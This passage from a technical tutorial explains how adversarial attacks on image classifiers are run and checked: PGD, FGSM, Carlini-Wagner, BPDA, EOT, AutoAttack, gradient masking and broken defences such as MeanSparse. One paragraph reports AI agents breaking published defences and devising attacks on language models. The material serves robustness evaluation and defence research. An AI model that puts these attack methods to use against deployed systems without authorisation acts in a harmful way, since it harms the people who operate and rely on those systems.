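The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, a step size of 0.1 and no random start. Raising the loss means lowering the score, so each step moves every value by 0.1 against the sign of its weight. The first and third values go down, and the second goes up.

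| Step | Image after the step | Image after projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.7) | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.4, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.6) | −0.2 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.6) | −0.2 |

The label changes at step two, so a program that checks the label would stop there. If the program continues, the third step moves every value to a distance of 0.3 from its original, and the projection then returns every value to where it was after step two.

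Each step lowered the score by 0.4, which is the step size times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. That sum is the ℓ1 norm of the weights, written ‖w‖₁. No change with an ℓ∞ size of ε can lower a linear score by more than ε‖w‖₁, and no change with an ℓ2 length of ε can lower it by more than ε‖w‖₂. The smallest budget that brings a positive score s down to zero is therefore

$$\varepsilon_\infty = \frac{s}{\|w\|_1} = \frac{0.6}{4} = 0.15 \qquad\qquad \varepsilon_2 = \frac{s}{\|w\|_2} = \frac{0.6}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.245$$

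and anything beyond it flips the label, provided that no pixel value hits 0 or 1 on the way. The cheapest ℓ∞ change is (−0.15, +0.15, −0.15). The cheapest ℓ2 change is (−0.2, +0.1, −0.1), which is proportional to the weights and spends most on the first value. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, the lowest score that any attacker could reach is 0.11, so the image would be provably safe.

The same geometry extends to several classes. *DeepFool* (2015) explains that a linear classifier has a flat boundary between the true class and each wrong class, and that the smallest ℓ2 change that changes the prediction goes straight to the nearest boundary.

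### One step and many steps

On a linear model, a single step of size ε does everything that PGD can do. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed using that step on neural networks too, and named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is ℓ∞ PGD with one step, α = ε and no random start. The ℓ2 counterpart divides the gradient by its length, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists it as "Fast Gradient L2".

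Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. It also worked on deeper networks, including a CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images at ε = 0.1 on preprocessed pixel values.

However, many deep networks consist of weighted sums and units that output zero below a threshold, so the score is made of linear pieces, and its slopes change wherever two pieces meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the line from an image to its FGSM version and found that it crosses many such pieces, more than a line in a random direction tends to, so the gradient at the original image describes only the first part of the line.

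Carlini and Wagner, however, found that the target class's score rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to an adversarial example. They tested 1,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and the correlation was above 0.9. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a line with many small kinks can still be nearly straight. But Carlini and Wagner drew their lines to adversarial examples that a long search had found. An attacker starting at the original image doesn't know the direction of that line, and the first gradient may point elsewhere. Some of the successful perturbations that Mądry and colleagues found even pointed partly against the first gradient.

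Recomputing the slopes after every short step, as PGD does, makes the attack much stronger. At ε = 8/255, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network in their tests kept 32.7% accuracy under FGSM and 3.5% under PGD with 20 steps. A network trained on FGSM images correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM images, 90.3% of unaltered images and 0.0% of PGD images, because it had learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces. When measuring robustness, FGSM is therefore useful mainly as a quick test of the code.

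### Number of steps and step size

The step size and the number of steps are best chosen together, because their product limits how far the attack can move a pixel value. Twenty steps of ε/100 cover only a fifth of the budget ε. After a random start, a value may have to move as far as 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with steps of two brightness levels and a budget of eight. Their 20-step test attack could move a value 40 levels, five times the budget. The 7-step version they used during training could move it 14 levels, slightly less than the 16-level width of the range.

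A smaller step size α allows finer adjustments but needs more iterations to cover the same distance. With α = 2ε, each step leaves every value either ε above or ε below its original, so the attack only visits corners of the box. With α = ε/4 and no random start, each value can change by one of nine amounts, from −ε to ε in increments of ε/4.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 defended networks, with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. A step size of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. The 2ε step was best mainly on networks with gradient masking, where small steps provide little useful information.

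Auto-PGD, a variant of projected gradient descent, begins with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls. With the cross-entropy loss, it reduced mean robust accuracy over the 43 networks to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the best fixed step. A sensible fixed step therefore leaves accuracy less than a percentage point higher on average, though the gap can be much larger on a particular network.

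Doldo and colleagues report the reverse, with fixed-step PGD often beating Auto-PGD, but their Auto-PGD results look wrong. Both papers attack the same CIFAR-10 network, with the same clean accuracy of 89.69% and the same budget. Croce and Hein reduced its accuracy to 61.74% using Auto-PGD with 100 steps and cross-entropy. Doldo and colleagues used 500 steps, divided among five starts, and reduced it only to 69.35%. Their attack used more steps but left accuracy 7.6 points higher, probably because of how they ran it. Their results for plain PGD do not depend on the Auto-PGD runs.

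PGD fools most of the images it can fool within a few steps. Doldo and colleagues ran up to 1,000 steps of ε/4 on twelve defended networks, and on eleven of them the median successful attack took three steps. Because each attack started from the original image, three steps could use at most three quarters of the perturbation budget. But a few images take hundreds of steps or more, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. This is the reason for a limit of 1,000 steps, which Doldo and colleagues describe as long-standing advice.

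A high step count does not guarantee a strong attack. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few steps unless the step size is tiny, and that a tiny step size did not give better final results. In an attack reported as "1,000-step PGD", most of the steps may have barely increased the loss.

### Restarts and the 100,000-start experiment

PGD can get stuck on a low peak of the loss. The usual remedy is to run it several times from different random points and to count an image as robust only if it withstands every run. Mądry and colleagues give results for their network for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits:

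| Steps per run | Runs per image | Total steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

More steps and more restarts both help here. The table has no single run of 800 steps, so it does not show whether restarts are a better use of computing time than longer runs. The benefit of restarts seems smaller on CIFAR-10. Doldo and colleagues attacked three networks with 500 steps per image, jumping to a new random point whenever a run got stuck. Accuracy was 0.1 to 0.3 points lower than with a single run.

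The evidence that PGD's peaks have similar heights comes from a much larger experiment. Mądry and colleagues took five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each, and ran it from each point until the loss stopped rising. They tested both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers, and these losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

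The runs ended at different peaks of the loss. These peaks were about as far apart as random points in the box, and their directions from the original image were nearly perpendicular. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss was lower in the middle than at the ends but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that if PGD keeps finding peaks of the same height, other first-order attacks, which use only the loss and its gradient, will not find much higher ones. They argued that a network that withstands PGD should therefore withstand all first-order attacks. They compared the limit to first-order attacks with cryptography, which usually proves security only against attackers with limited computing time. They regarded this limit as realistic because nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning is first-order.

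The argument assumes that the gradients are informative, which gradient masking can prevent. It also assumes that the attacker relies on gradients, but some attacks try random changes and keep those that help. Finally, it assumes that the sampled images are typical. If one image in ten had an unusually high peak, a sample of five would miss all such images 59% of the time.

For each image in the sample, the evidence is strong but limited to what PGD can reach. If 100,000 runs from random starting points produce no outlier, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to one. A different first-order attack might still find an outlier that PGD reaches so rarely.

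Similar peak heights also matter less when an image's losses cluster around the point where the classifier changes its answer, because some runs then succeed and others fail. This would explain why 20 restarts took almost three points off the MNIST accuracy even though the peaks were so alike. The conjecture has held up fairly well for the CIFAR-10 network, whose reported robust accuracy fell by three points under Croce and Hein's stronger attacks. Other defences that had passed a PGD test lost 20 points or more.

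### The loss and the target class

PGD needs a loss to climb, and it need not be the one used in training. The choice is usually between cross-entropy and a margin loss. Both start from the logits, the raw scores z that the network computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{margin} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

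The margin loss is positive exactly when some wrong class has a higher score than the true one, so raising it always pushes the image directly towards a wrong label. Cross-entropy also rises when probability spreads across several wrong classes, even if none of them overtakes the true class. If the network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is almost zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. The attack steps along the sign of the gradient, which is then also zero, so the image does not change.

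Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 on their 43 networks, and found a mean robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. A minority of networks seem to account for most of this difference. On the network that Mądry and colleagues trained, for example, cross-entropy was stronger by a point. An evaluator cannot know beforehand which loss will work better on a given network, and trying both only doubles the computation.

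Multiplying all of a network's logits by an extreme constant can weaken the margin loss too, without changing any labels. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss cancels the constant by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. On average, the DLR loss did about as well as the plain margin, but on individual networks the plain margin was up to 21 points worse and never more than five points better.

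So far the attacker has accepted any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t and tries to make the classifier output it. Code that Athalye published does this by descending the gradient of the cross-entropy for t and then clipping to the budget as usual. In the ℓ∞ update, α sign(g) becomes −α sign(g), where g is now the gradient for t instead of y.

Robust accuracy depends on whether an attack can produce any wrong label, so a single targeted run does not measure it. An attack may fail to get a truck classified as a frog but easily get it classified as an automobile. The evaluator has to try several targets and count the image as misclassified if any of them works. Carlini and Wagner regard the untargeted attack as a substitute that takes less compute but is often less accurate, because it follows whichever wrong class looks most promising at the moment and can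 get stuck on it.

Croce and Hein compared two versions of Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, an untargeted one with five random starts and a targeted one run against nine target classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, usually by one to four points but sometimes by about 12. The nine targeted runs used nearly twice as many steps as the five untargeted ones, which may account for some of the smaller differences. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually did better.

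Nine targets cover every wrong class in CIFAR-10. GTSRB has 42 wrong classes and AwA2 has 49, so the evaluator either runs the attack more times or targets only the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. Croce and Hein did the latter for datasets with many classes. For a 50 km/h speed limit sign, those classes would probably be the other speed limits.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

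PGD fixes the budget and looks for a wrong label inside it. The attack that Carlini and Wagner designed turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. In its ℓ2 form, it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\ 0\Big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is a margin loss for a target class t, and it is zero once t has the highest score. The constant c balances the two. The image keeps its label if c is too small, while a c that is too large makes the attack change the image more than necessary, so the program searches for the smallest c that works. The program writes each pixel value as (tanh v + 1)/2 and adjusts v instead, which keeps the value between 0 and 1 without clipping.

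Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses in the second term. On MNIST, the attack with cross-entropy always found an adversarial example, but its changes were about a quarter longer than with the margin loss. They attribute this to the uneven gradients described earlier, which make a c large enough to move the image from its starting point far too large afterwards.

They developed the attack to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image. They rounded pixel values to whole brightness levels before counting successes, and when rounding made an attack fail, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time.

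A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image. The share of images with a distance greater than ε is the robust accuracy at ε, so one run gives the whole curve of accuracy against ε. PGD returns a yes or no for each image at a single ε, so it needs a new run for every ε. If only one ε matters, as on most leaderboards, PGD takes far less compute because it doesn't search for the distance.

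The label "CW" in a table of results is ambiguous. Mądry and colleagues, for instance, use it for PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, run for 30 or 40 steps. That is a much lighter test than Carlini and Wagner's original attack, which used up to 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each in their comparison of losses.

### What an attack costs

Every PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and these take up nearly all the computing time. The amount of computation in a test can therefore be measured as the number of images times the number of steps times the number of runs. The table gives this product for the full test sets of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and for a sample of 500 AwA2 photographs, assuming that the program attacks every image and never stops early.

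| Attack | CIFAR-10 (10,000) | GTSRB (12,630) | AwA2 (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10,000 | 12,630 | 500 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 200,000 | 252,600 | 10,000 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 9 targets | 9 million | 11.4 million | 450,000 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 10 million | 12.6 million | 500,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 20 × 10,000 steps, 1 target | 2 billion | 2.5 billion | 100 million |

Each unit is one forward and one backward pass for one image. Training a network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for 200 epochs also takes ten million units. AwA2's count is low only because its sample is small, and each pass takes far more computation on a 224×224 image than on a 32×32 one.

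PGD takes fewer steps if it skips images that the classifier already gets wrong and stops as soon as the label changes. On the CIFAR-10 network with 89.69% clean accuracy, Doldo and colleagues needed 6.2 million steps instead of 10 million. The 6,201 images that PGD never fooled took 99.8% of these steps. Robust networks therefore take the most steps to test, because PGD runs the full 1,000 steps on every image it fails to fool.

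Doldo and colleagues found a way to reduce this part of the computation without changing the result. When PGD cannot fool the network, the image often cycles among the same few points on the surface of the box. A step overshoots, the projection brings the image back, and the next step overshoots the other way. Each step of plain PGD depends only on the current image, so once it returns to an earlier image, it will repeat the same loop forever. The program can stop there and record the image as robust to this attack. To detect repeats efficiently, it stores a short numerical fingerprint of each change instead of the whole image.

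On the same network, this reduced the total from 6.2 to 3.4 million steps, and on two other CIFAR-10 networks the reduction was more than 95%. The robust accuracies were identical to those from the full runs. The reduction is unpredictable. It was below 2% on two of four CIFAR-100 networks, because the images there kept moving without returning to an earlier point. The method also requires a fixed step size, no momentum, and a network that returns the same gradient each time for the same image, so it would not work on defences that add random noise.

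Many evaluators save time by matching the attack to the purpose. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes a typical arrangement of running plain PGD on the validation images after every round of training, to decide when to stop, and then running Auto-PGD and AutoAttack on the finished networks. Evaluators can also save time within a single test by first running PGD for a few steps and setting aside the images that are already misclassified. They can then use slower methods, such as restarts, targeted attacks and alternative losses, on only the remaining images.

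## Checking whether the attack was strong enough

Accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on true robustness, because the attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the classifier on the altered image, but if PGD fails on an image, a stronger attack might still succeed unless a proof rules that out. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas the designer of a defence has to show that no method does.

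### Gradient masking and its remedies

PGD relies on the gradient to find changes to an image that increase the loss. In some models, the gradient is useless for this even though adversarial examples still exist, a problem called gradient masking. Robust accuracy measured with PGD is then high, but a different attack can sharply lower it.

One cause is a step that has no useful slope, such as rounding. The linear scorer from the worked example had weights (2, −1, 1) and bias −1, and it gave the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) a score of 0.6. Suppose a defence first rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel value usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the slope of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. The gradient of the whole system is then zero too, and PGD never leaves its starting point. But the image (0.3, 0.4, 0.6) is still within the budget of 0.2, and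 its score is still −0.2.

Athalye and colleagues get around such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the real defence, including the rounding, on the forward pass, but replaces the rounding with a smooth function that gives similar values on the backward pass. Rounding changes its input only slightly, so the simplest stand-in is a function that returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. In the example, the gradient becomes (2, −1, 1) again, and two steps of 0.1 flip the label as before. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. In their tests, the attack worked much worse or not at all when the stand-in was also used on the forward pass.

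Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers had combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, which is about 8/255. The attack replaced each jump from zero to one with a smooth ramp and cut accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding reaches about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the attack used in training, which was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

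Randomness is another cause. Some defences switch off random units in the network, or resize the image by a random amount before classifying it. A single gradient then describes one random draw, while the next classification uses a different one. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n draws r₁, …, rₙ:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y)$$

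An attack using ten random draws per step reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation size of 0.031 against a CIFAR-10 defence that switches off random units. The defence's designers had tested it with a single gradient step. The designers of a random-resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but EOT reduced their classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%.

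Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence passes the image through a long chain of computations. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to repair an image before classification, and its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to bypass the chain on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 9%. If a defence moves each image to the nearest "natural" one, the attacker can instead search only among images that this step leaves unchanged. Athalye and colleagues call this reparameterisation.

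An overconfident network can mask gradients without any special component, because the computer rounds the tiny gradient of its cross-entropy to zero. For example, if the true class has a logit 110 higher than its closest rival, the rival's probability is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number. Dividing all logits by ten doesn't change the predicted labels, but it raises the rival's probability to about 0.00002, which restores the gradient. Croce and Hein found this fault in a CIFAR-10 network whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. PGD hardly worked on it until they divided the logits by a constant. Switching from cross-entropy to their DLR loss also restores the gradient.

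### Defences that failed under adaptive attacks

BPDA and EOT are tools for adaptive attacks, which an attacker tailors to a particular defence after studying it. Athalye and colleagues used them on nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training. The network by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and a related method kept 15% at about half that budget.

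Designers quickly began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested, but the results hardly improved. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no designers ran such tests in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, most of which had passed an adaptive test, and reduced the accuracy of every one. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

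One of the thirteen defenses, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the loss consists of small plateaus with jumps between them, and the gradient describes only the current plateau. The designers had run PGD for 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues ran 400 steps, but the loss jumped up and down without rising reliably. They then averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. This took about two million evaluations per image and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

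In other cases the gradients were fine but the attack was climbing the wrong loss. A defence called "The Odds are Odd" adds noise to each input and rejects the input if its logits shift too much. PGD produces images with abnormally high confidence in the wrong class, while minimum-norm attacks stop so close to the boundary that noise flips the label back. The detector can recognise both. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and ran PGD to minimise

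$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

where z(x') stands for the logits of the attacked image. The result has the logits of a normal picture. Every attack fooled the classifier, and the detector, which had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, caught 17% of them with one noise source and 10% with ten. After the attack also averaged over the noise, it caught none.

A third defence produced a random score, and its classifier mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any given try. An attacker could submit the same picture until the label came out wrong. Evaluators of random defences therefore need a rule for what counts as a successful attack. For some of their results, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

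These attacks did not take long to build. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) records every keystroke of one, which took two and a half hours from the first look at the code to the final break. The work requires expertise more than time, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate it, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences.

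*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published image defences on their own. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as exercises but only 37% of those in researchers' original code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the later Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%. Far more capable models have appeared since, so agents can probably break more than 37% of the real defences now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents also devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier ones, though on language models rather than image classifiers.

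An evaluator can verify an agent's successful attack as easily as any other, by classifying the altered images and measuring the size of the changes. If the agent fails, that is no stronger evidence that the classifier is robust than a failed PGD attack would be.

### What AutoAttack does

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning by the evaluator. It consists of four attacks:

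- **APGD-CE** runs Auto-PGD once for 100 steps with the cross-entropy loss.
- **APGD-T** runs Auto-PGD for 100 steps against each of nine target classes with a targeted DLR loss.
- **FAB-T** looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine target classes, and treats the boundary as flat at every step.
- **Square Attack** tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the classifier's scores but no gradients.

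An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This is stricter than taking the lowest of the four accuracies measured under each attack separately, because different attacks may succeed on different images.

The targeted loss needed a small repair. With the untargeted denominator, a target t that happened to have the third-highest logit would make numerator and denominator equal, so the loss would stay at −1 and the gradient would be zero. Croce and Hein therefore use the average of the third and fourth logits:

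$$\text{Targeted-DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

Here π₁, π₂ and so on list the classes from the highest logit to the lowest.

Plain PGD keeps the same step size whether or not the loss is rising, and it runs the same way with 20 steps as with 1,000. Auto-PGD changes both by reviewing its step size, initially 2ε, at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, the program halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

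1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, this means fewer than 17 of 22.
2. The program did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the program restarts the search from the best image found so far. If it halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, the step size at a budget of 8/255 falls from 16 brightness levels to a sixteenth of one level. A longer run has proportionally longer intervals between checkpoints, so it spends more steps exploring before refining.

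Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in 48 cases, by more than 10 points in 13 of them and by more than 30 in eight. In the remaining case it came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken PGD with 180 restarts. Four of the CIFAR-10 networks show why one attack is not enough:

| Defence | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
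|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

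On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a point. On each of the other three networks, at least one attack is more than 35 points worse than the best. The second row is the overconfident network described above, on which the cross-entropy attack breaks almost no images. In the last row, FAB-T breaks no images and the gradient-free Square Attack does best. Across all 49 networks, APGD-T was the most reliable of the four attacks and was never more than 12 points worse than the best.

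AutoAttack applies the same procedure to every classifier, which is also a weakness. It does not replace non-differentiable steps as BPDA does, so it may miss adversarial examples that BPDA would find. Its standard version is unsuitable for randomised defences. For these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and left out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can push them back across it.

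The RobustBench leaderboard has a column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found, next to the one for AutoAttack. For a k-winners-take-all network, 30 restarts of Square Attack and another run of APGD-CE lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. A network with a layer based on differential equations had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but this fell to 64.20% when evaluators also tried adversarial examples made using the network its designers had started from.

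### MeanSparse: a record that BPDA removed

The second-ranked CIFAR-10 classifier in a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026 is a less obvious case. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, take a network that has already gone through adversarial training and insert a filter before each activation function, the simple nonlinear step between layers. The filter works on one channel at a time, a channel being a group of units that look for the same pattern in different parts of the picture. For each channel, they measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images. The filter then changes a value a to

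$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Amini and colleagues argue that values near the mean carry little information, so removing them hardly harms the network but leaves an attacker less room for small manipulations. Clean accuracy barely changed on the first network they modified, going from 93.27% to 93.24%.

The filter's output is constant inside the filtered range, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues note that this would stop the network from learning, so they add the filter only after training. PGD also gets no gradient through the filtered values. If a channel's values followed a normal distribution, an α of 0.25 would cut the gradient for about 20% of them. The other 80% still pass a gradient on, so the attack works almost as usual and the results look plausible.

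The way they chose α adds to the problem. They tried several values and, among those that did not noticeably reduce clean accuracy, selected the one with the highest robust accuracy. Since they measured robust accuracy with ordinary Auto-PGD, a value could score well by masking gradients as well as by making the model more robust.

Evaluators later ran both versions of Auto-PGD with BPDA, and RobustBench lists the results for two networks:

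| Original network | Original under AutoAttack | MeanSparse under AutoAttack | MeanSparse under Auto-PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Under AutoAttack, the filter seems to add 1.57 points to the first network and 1.01 to the second. Under BPDA, the modified networks score 0.61 and 2.13 points below the originals. All of these figures are upper limits, so the BPDA results do not prove that the filter weakened either network, but they do remove the evidence that it helped.

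RobustBench now ranks the larger MeanSparse network by the 73.10% figure, behind the unmodified network. It flags the AutoAttack results for the differential-equation network and k-winners-take-all as potentially unreliable, but not those for MeanSparse. In July 2026, Bunzel still named MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%, because that comparison uses only AutoAttack scores. Anyone who copies a robust accuracy from the leaderboard should therefore check whether it is the AutoAttack score or the one used for ranking.

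### Warning signs

An evaluator can look for masking before designing an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues list the first four checks below, and the last follows from how PGD searches.

| Check | Expected result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Compare FGSM with PGD | PGD breaks more images | One step breaks more than many |
| Compare gradient-free and transfer attacks with white-box PGD | PGD breaks more images | The attacker with less information does better |
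| Try 100,000 random changes on images that PGD could not break | No adversarial examples | Random search finds some |
| Raise ε | Accuracy falls steadily to zero | Accuracy levels off above zero |
| Add steps and restarts | Accuracy soon stops falling | Accuracy keeps falling |

Several of the broken defences had shown such signs in their designers' own results. The white-box attack left thermometer encoding with 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples from another network cut it to 67%. In the paper on k-winners-take-all, attacks that minimise the ℓ2 norm did nearly as well under an ℓ∞ budget as attacks made for that budget. Tramèr and colleagues take this as a sign that the ℓ∞ attacks were weak.

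The test with larger budgets can end at a budget where the limit on robust accuracy is known. At an ℓ∞ budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which a classifier without randomness always gives the same label. That label is right for only 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so a robust accuracy above 10% at this budget proves that the attack is failing. The limit is 2% for a sample of 500 AwA2 photographs with ten of each animal, and on GTSRB it is the share of the largest class in the test set. At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can produce any picture, and accuracy should be zero.

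An attack that fails any of the five checks needs work, but one that passes them all may still be too weak. MeanSparse, for example, leaves most of the gradient intact, so PGD would probably beat FGSM and random search, and accuracy would fall as ε rises. But an evaluator who read the filter's definition would see the flat section at once. The check therefore includes reading the code for rounding, thresholds, sorting, random numbers and loops.

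### Auto-ART's automatic test for masking

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a tool that automatically checks for gradient masking before running any computationally intensive attack. It flags masking if at least two of three signals exceed their thresholds. The first signal is the average ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient over the test images, with a threshold of 0.1. The second is the difference between the results of white-box and black-box attacks, with a threshold of 0.15. The third is how much the gradient changes when the tool adds a little noise to the image.

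The tool flagged 11 of 12 set-ups with known masking, or 92%. Talluri gives a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 100%, which is wide because there were only twelve cases. The interval is also too optimistic, since Talluri chose the gradient threshold to reach 92% on those same cases. A fair estimate would need new cases. The paper does not name the twelve set-ups, so readers cannot check whether they resemble the defences that fool evaluators in practice.

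It is also unclear whether the tool raises false alarms. It flagged two of ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, but the leaderboard lists no attack that did better than AutoAttack on either, so there is no independent sign that their gradients are misleading. For one of the two, Talluri's table combines one network's clean accuracy (87.30%) with another's robust accuracy (60.27%). RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 62.79% for the network with 87.30% clean accuracy.

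The first signal is also questionable because it treats a large gradient as a sign of masking, whereas an overconfident network masks its gradients by making them vanish. The neural level-set network in the AutoAttack table would have an average gradient close to zero and pass this check. The second signal would probably detect the masking, since APGD-CE left the network with 79.67% accuracy and Square Attack left it with 47.99%. The third signal would not, because noise would hardly change a gradient that is zero almost everywhere. With only one of the three signals triggered, the tool would raise no flag.

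Screening a large network takes about 15 seconds, while AutoAttack takes an hour and a half on the same graphics card. Screening is quick enough that a flag is a reasonable prompt to look more closely, but the lack of one doesn't justify skipping BPDA or a gradient-free attack.

### Certification: a lower limit

Certification computes a guarantee that covers every change within the budget at once, including changes that no known attack would find.

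For the linear scorer, a perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change the score by at most ε‖w‖₁. At a budget of 0.1, the score stays between 0.2 and 1.0, so the label cannot change. At a budget of 0.2, the range is −0.2 to 1.4, so the bound no longer guarantees that the label stays the same.

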